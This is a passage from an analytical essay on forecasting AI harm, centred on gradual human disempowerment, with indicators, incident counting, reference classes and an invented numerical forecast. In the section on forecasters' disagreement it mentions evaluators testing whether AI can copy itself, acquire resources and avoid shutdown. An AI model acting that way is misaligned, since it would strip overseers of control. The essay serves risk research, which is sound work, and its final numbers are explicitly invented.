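Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Low influence on one date establishes only the first condition. Forecast questions about an indicator's value on a given date therefore need a companion question about whether people could realistically restore their influence.

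People can observe whether attempts to reverse a loss succeed, but not whether the loss is permanent. A forecast question might therefore be, "If a national parliament orders an agency to return a class of decisions from AI to officials before 2035, will officials be making most of those decisions a year later?" A panel would settle it from the agency's records, and the forecast would get a Brier score. If no parliament tries, the question is void. A void result is ambiguous, because parliaments may see no need to try or may have given up.

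Agencies could also run drills. If a tax office can switch off its AI system for a week and still process returns, the loss of skill is probably reversible for now. Announcing a drill weakens the test, because managers can prepare for it in a way they couldn't for an emergency.

Researchers have tried reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve in a century or never. This method rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. It has worked in some real settings, including forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. It works less well once a tournament has published its medians, because forecasters can then score well by repeating them.

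### Indicators that cut both ways

Workers' share of income has a long record, but it can fall while people live comfortably on dividends. People's total share, including state benefits, could miss harm because it could stay high while people depended entirely on the state. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud says that if combinations of humans and AI win the legal status of humans, the official human share of output could stay high while most of the money goes to machines.

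Land and energy are harder to redefine, but data centres may use more electricity only because people find AI useful. The indicator may also change late. In Wilbin's extracts from the interview, Duvenaud expects competition for land or power only after the machine economy has doubled many times. The share of income that the poorest tenth of households spend on food and electricity would show the pressure more directly, although it also rises after a bad harvest.

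The main difficulty in tracking decisions made without human review is defining review. *Memetic Capture* (2026), which proposes an index of human influence over culture, counts oversight as meaningful only if a person has the authority to override the system and does so above a minimum documented rate. This test excludes officials who approve everything, but it also excludes oversight of a good system that seldom needs correcting. Staff could also meet the minimum by overriding trivial recommendations.

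The rest of the index has similar gaps. It measures how much culture AI produces, how much time people spend with AI instead of each other, and how diverse AI-generated culture is compared with human work. The diversity score reaches its maximum whenever AI output is at least as varied as the human baseline, even if people have stopped making anything themselves. Publishing the parts separately would be safer than relying on one total.

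Excess mortality depends on a modelled baseline when the harm began long ago. It can miss disempowerment, which may kill nobody, and it misses population decline caused by people having fewer children. The birth rate is no substitute, since it also falls when women gain education and freedom.

Duvenaud describes a proposed Gradual Disempowerment Index that some of his co-authors on Kulveit and colleagues' paper are working on. It would turn the hypothesis that people gradually lose influence into concrete questions for experts, superforecasters and prediction markets. The hardest part is defining what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it. He once suggested tracking sexually transmitted infections, because a steep fall might mean that people had become isolated, though it might equally mean that public health had greatly improved. He compares people to a turkey that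 a farmer feeds every day. Each meal looks like evidence that the farmer means well, but it also fits the theory that the farmer is fattening the turkey for slaughter.

The Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus is a rough precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, older measures of democracy rely so heavily on expert opinion that they are unlikely to convince a sceptic. Sceptics can at least take part in an index built on forecasts.

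Duvenaud is also helping to train language models on text from before a cutoff such as 1930. He wants to test how well they predict later headlines, then apply the same method to the present. Predicting free text avoids a bias in ordinary test questions, which people often choose because something happened. But newspapers mostly report incidents, so a model that predicts headlines well could still miss a slow harm. Predicting statistical yearbooks would be a better test of whether a model can forecast slow harm.

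Even good indicators may not bring forecasters into agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would narrow the gap between sceptics and worriers. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected its answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and worrier. Near-term economic effects made little difference, and participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be reassuring or alarming. These results concern existential catastrophe as the study defined it, so they may understate how far an economic indicator would move a forecast of displacement. Forecasters would be sensible to write down in advance how each reading would change their estimates.

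### Counting AI incidents

Researchers have begun to catalogue AI incidents. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents from 5,300 reports in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) explains that the database depends on media reports, so it overrepresents prominent cases and misses minor ones. EM-DAT has the same weakness with disasters. A rise in the AI incident count could mean that AI has become more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested in it.

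One proposal is to treat incident counts as doctors treat imperfect reports of disease, by correcting for reporting delays, dividing by a measure of use, and asking experts to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". For self-driving cars, the researchers could compare 75 incidents in the database with the collision reports that California requires, and measure use by distance driven. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects, which is a much weaker measure.

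Abraham and colleagues' "endemic and unmitigated" phase improves on a disaster list because it describes harm that has become routine and stays at a high level. But a harm reaches that phase only through reported incidents. If AI systems slowly weaken people's judgement or bargaining power and no report describes a case, the harm stays in the first phase indefinitely. Abraham and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence in this phase does not show that the harm is absent.

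Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call the wider problem "trajectory neglect", the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use when safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. In their example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and acceptable, but together the replies make other explanations harder to consider.

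They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see:

- Salience: a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a gradual loss of independence leaves no comparable record.
- Attribution: a lonely person may use a chatbot because they are lonely, or become lonelier because they use it.
- Measurement: researchers have to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and an average can conceal a harmed minority.

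Li and colleagues argue from social media research and present no new measurements of harm from AI. They do not claim that accumulating harms are as severe as extinction, and they cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. They establish the narrower, useful point that a sample of acceptable answers is not evidence that years of use are safe.

### A weight for each branch

Since sudden and slow harm need different models, a forecaster can give each its own branch and then combine them:

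P(harm) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

Here w₁ is the probability that a process capable of sudden harm is at work, w₂ is the probability that a slow process is at work, and w₃ is the probability of neither, so the weights add up to 1. Each P is the probability of harm by the chosen date in the corresponding case. If both processes could be at work at the same time, the forecaster needs a rule to avoid counting the same future twice, such as assigning it to whichever process does serious damage first.

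The sudden branch can use a yearly rate, perhaps starting from base rates such as Steinhardt's. The slow branch needs a stock, its rate of drift and a limit. The weights on the branches come from arguments about how AI will develop, and the forecaster can revise them as measurements arrive. If a reading is three times as likely under slow harm as under neither kind of harm, the ratio of w₂ (slow harm) to w₃ (neither) triples.

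### Which past cases?

Reference classes can supply a starting estimate for a branch, but the estimate depends heavily on which class is chosen. Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for extinction caused by superhuman AI and used each to estimate the chance over fifty years.

| Reference class | What it contains | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
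| Species that meet a much more intelligent species | Large animals lost after humans arrived, projected mammal extinctions, island birds that met invasive mammals | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known threats of human extinction | Bioterrorism and biological warfare on a power law, asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Inventions he judged threatening, none of which caused extinction | 3.94% | 2.78% |

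The first mean is more than 1,200 times the second. The 5.99% mean for a neighbouring class is easy to confuse with the 6.69%, but it measures the share of resources that an intelligent species takes from others.

The classes also differ in how quickly the harm happens. The species class mostly contains losses from hunting and land conversion, spread over centuries or millennia. The class of known threats mostly contains sudden events, and its bioterrorism figure comes from the kind of power law used for casualty tails. So choosing a class in effect means choosing between slow and sudden harm. It would be more consistent to use the species cases for the slow branch and the known threats for the sudden one, although an AI attack, unlike an asteroid strike, would be deliberate.

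The estimate also depends on choices made within a reference class. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff uses that 50% as one estimate, and also divides it by the eight species of great ape to get 6.25%, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He then adjusts for time, assuming that superhuman AI would act faster than humans did.

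For inventions, he starts from a standard prior for rare events, Beta(0.5, 0.5). After n threatening inventions and no extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is then 0.5/(n + 1), which is 6.25% for seven inventions and 0.61% for 81. His own estimates run from 0.61% to 6.33%, so they depend almost entirely on how many inventions he considers threatening.

His summary ranges are 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction caused by AI by 2070, and 5% to 60% for the share of human resources that AI would control. He expects the risk of permanent disempowerment to fall between the two. On these figures, a large loss of control is much more likely than extinction, which is a reason to ask about it separately.

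### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects using this approach for public decisions. An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because the physics is well understood, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Estimates of AI extinction risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". The essay argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine.

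A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. The essay compares a hypothetical forecaster who knows every true probability with one who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. Telling which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. Only about 1,000 of these forecasts would concern events with a true chance below 1%. That is still far more than any human tournament could ask about extinction, so the essay is right that nobody can directly check a forecaster's skill at predicting it.

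The objection is weaker against forecasts of measured quantities. Workers' share of income and electricity use have decades of data, and their next ten years are no more unprecedented than those of any other economic series. Forecasts of them can be checked by 2036. The essay's criticism largely holds for the uncertain step of inferring a lasting loss from a falling indicator.

Freitas-Groff answers a similar complaint by saying that a reference class should begin a discussion, not end it. Writing out the branches also helps discussion, because a critic who rejects the total can say whether she disputes the weight, the drift or the limit, and policymakers can see which measurement would be worth paying for. A 10% estimate is still not solid enough to justify a costly law by itself, but it can justify cheaper steps, such as collecting the data or keeping officials able to take a task back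 from AI.

### An invented forecast

Every number in this example is invented. The forecaster writes on 1 January 2027.

Her question is whether AI will cause severe harm by the end of 2056. Either of two outcomes counts:

1. AI kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years.
2. The bottom 90% of households in 20 large economies earn less than 25% of national income from work and property by the end of 2051, and still do five years later. State benefits do not count, because a government could withdraw them.

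A panel chosen jointly by sceptics and worriers decides whether AI was the main cause. The share starts at 50%, 25 points from the limit, and its volatility is 2 points in every branch.

In the sudden branch, the chance of an attack that meets the first condition is 1% a year, or 1 − e^(−0.3) = 26% over 30 years. In the slow branch, the share falls by 0.8 points a year on average, and the crossing formula gives a 38% chance that it passes the limit within 25 years. She thinks governments would restore the share in time in 60% of those cases, which leaves a 15% chance. In the third branch, the share has no trend, and the same calculation gives 0.5%.

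| Branch | Weight | Chance of severe harm within the branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden attack | 15% | 26% | 3.9% |
| Slow displacement | 45% | 15% | 6.9% |
| Neither | 40% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 11% |

If she had asked only about deaths within five years, her answer would have been 3.9%.

The total is sensitive to the drift in the slow branch. A fall of 0.4 points a year would give 6%, and a fall of 1.2 points would give 18%. She reports that range beside the 11%.

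She also forecasts that the share at the end of 2036 will be about 42% in the slow branch and 50% in the others, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the share is 40% and there has been no attack, the weight on slow displacement rises to 74% and her forecast for 2056 rises to 15%. If the share is still 50%, the weight falls to 27% and the forecast to 4%. She publishes both 2056 forecasts in 2027 so that readers can check in 2036 whether she keeps to them.
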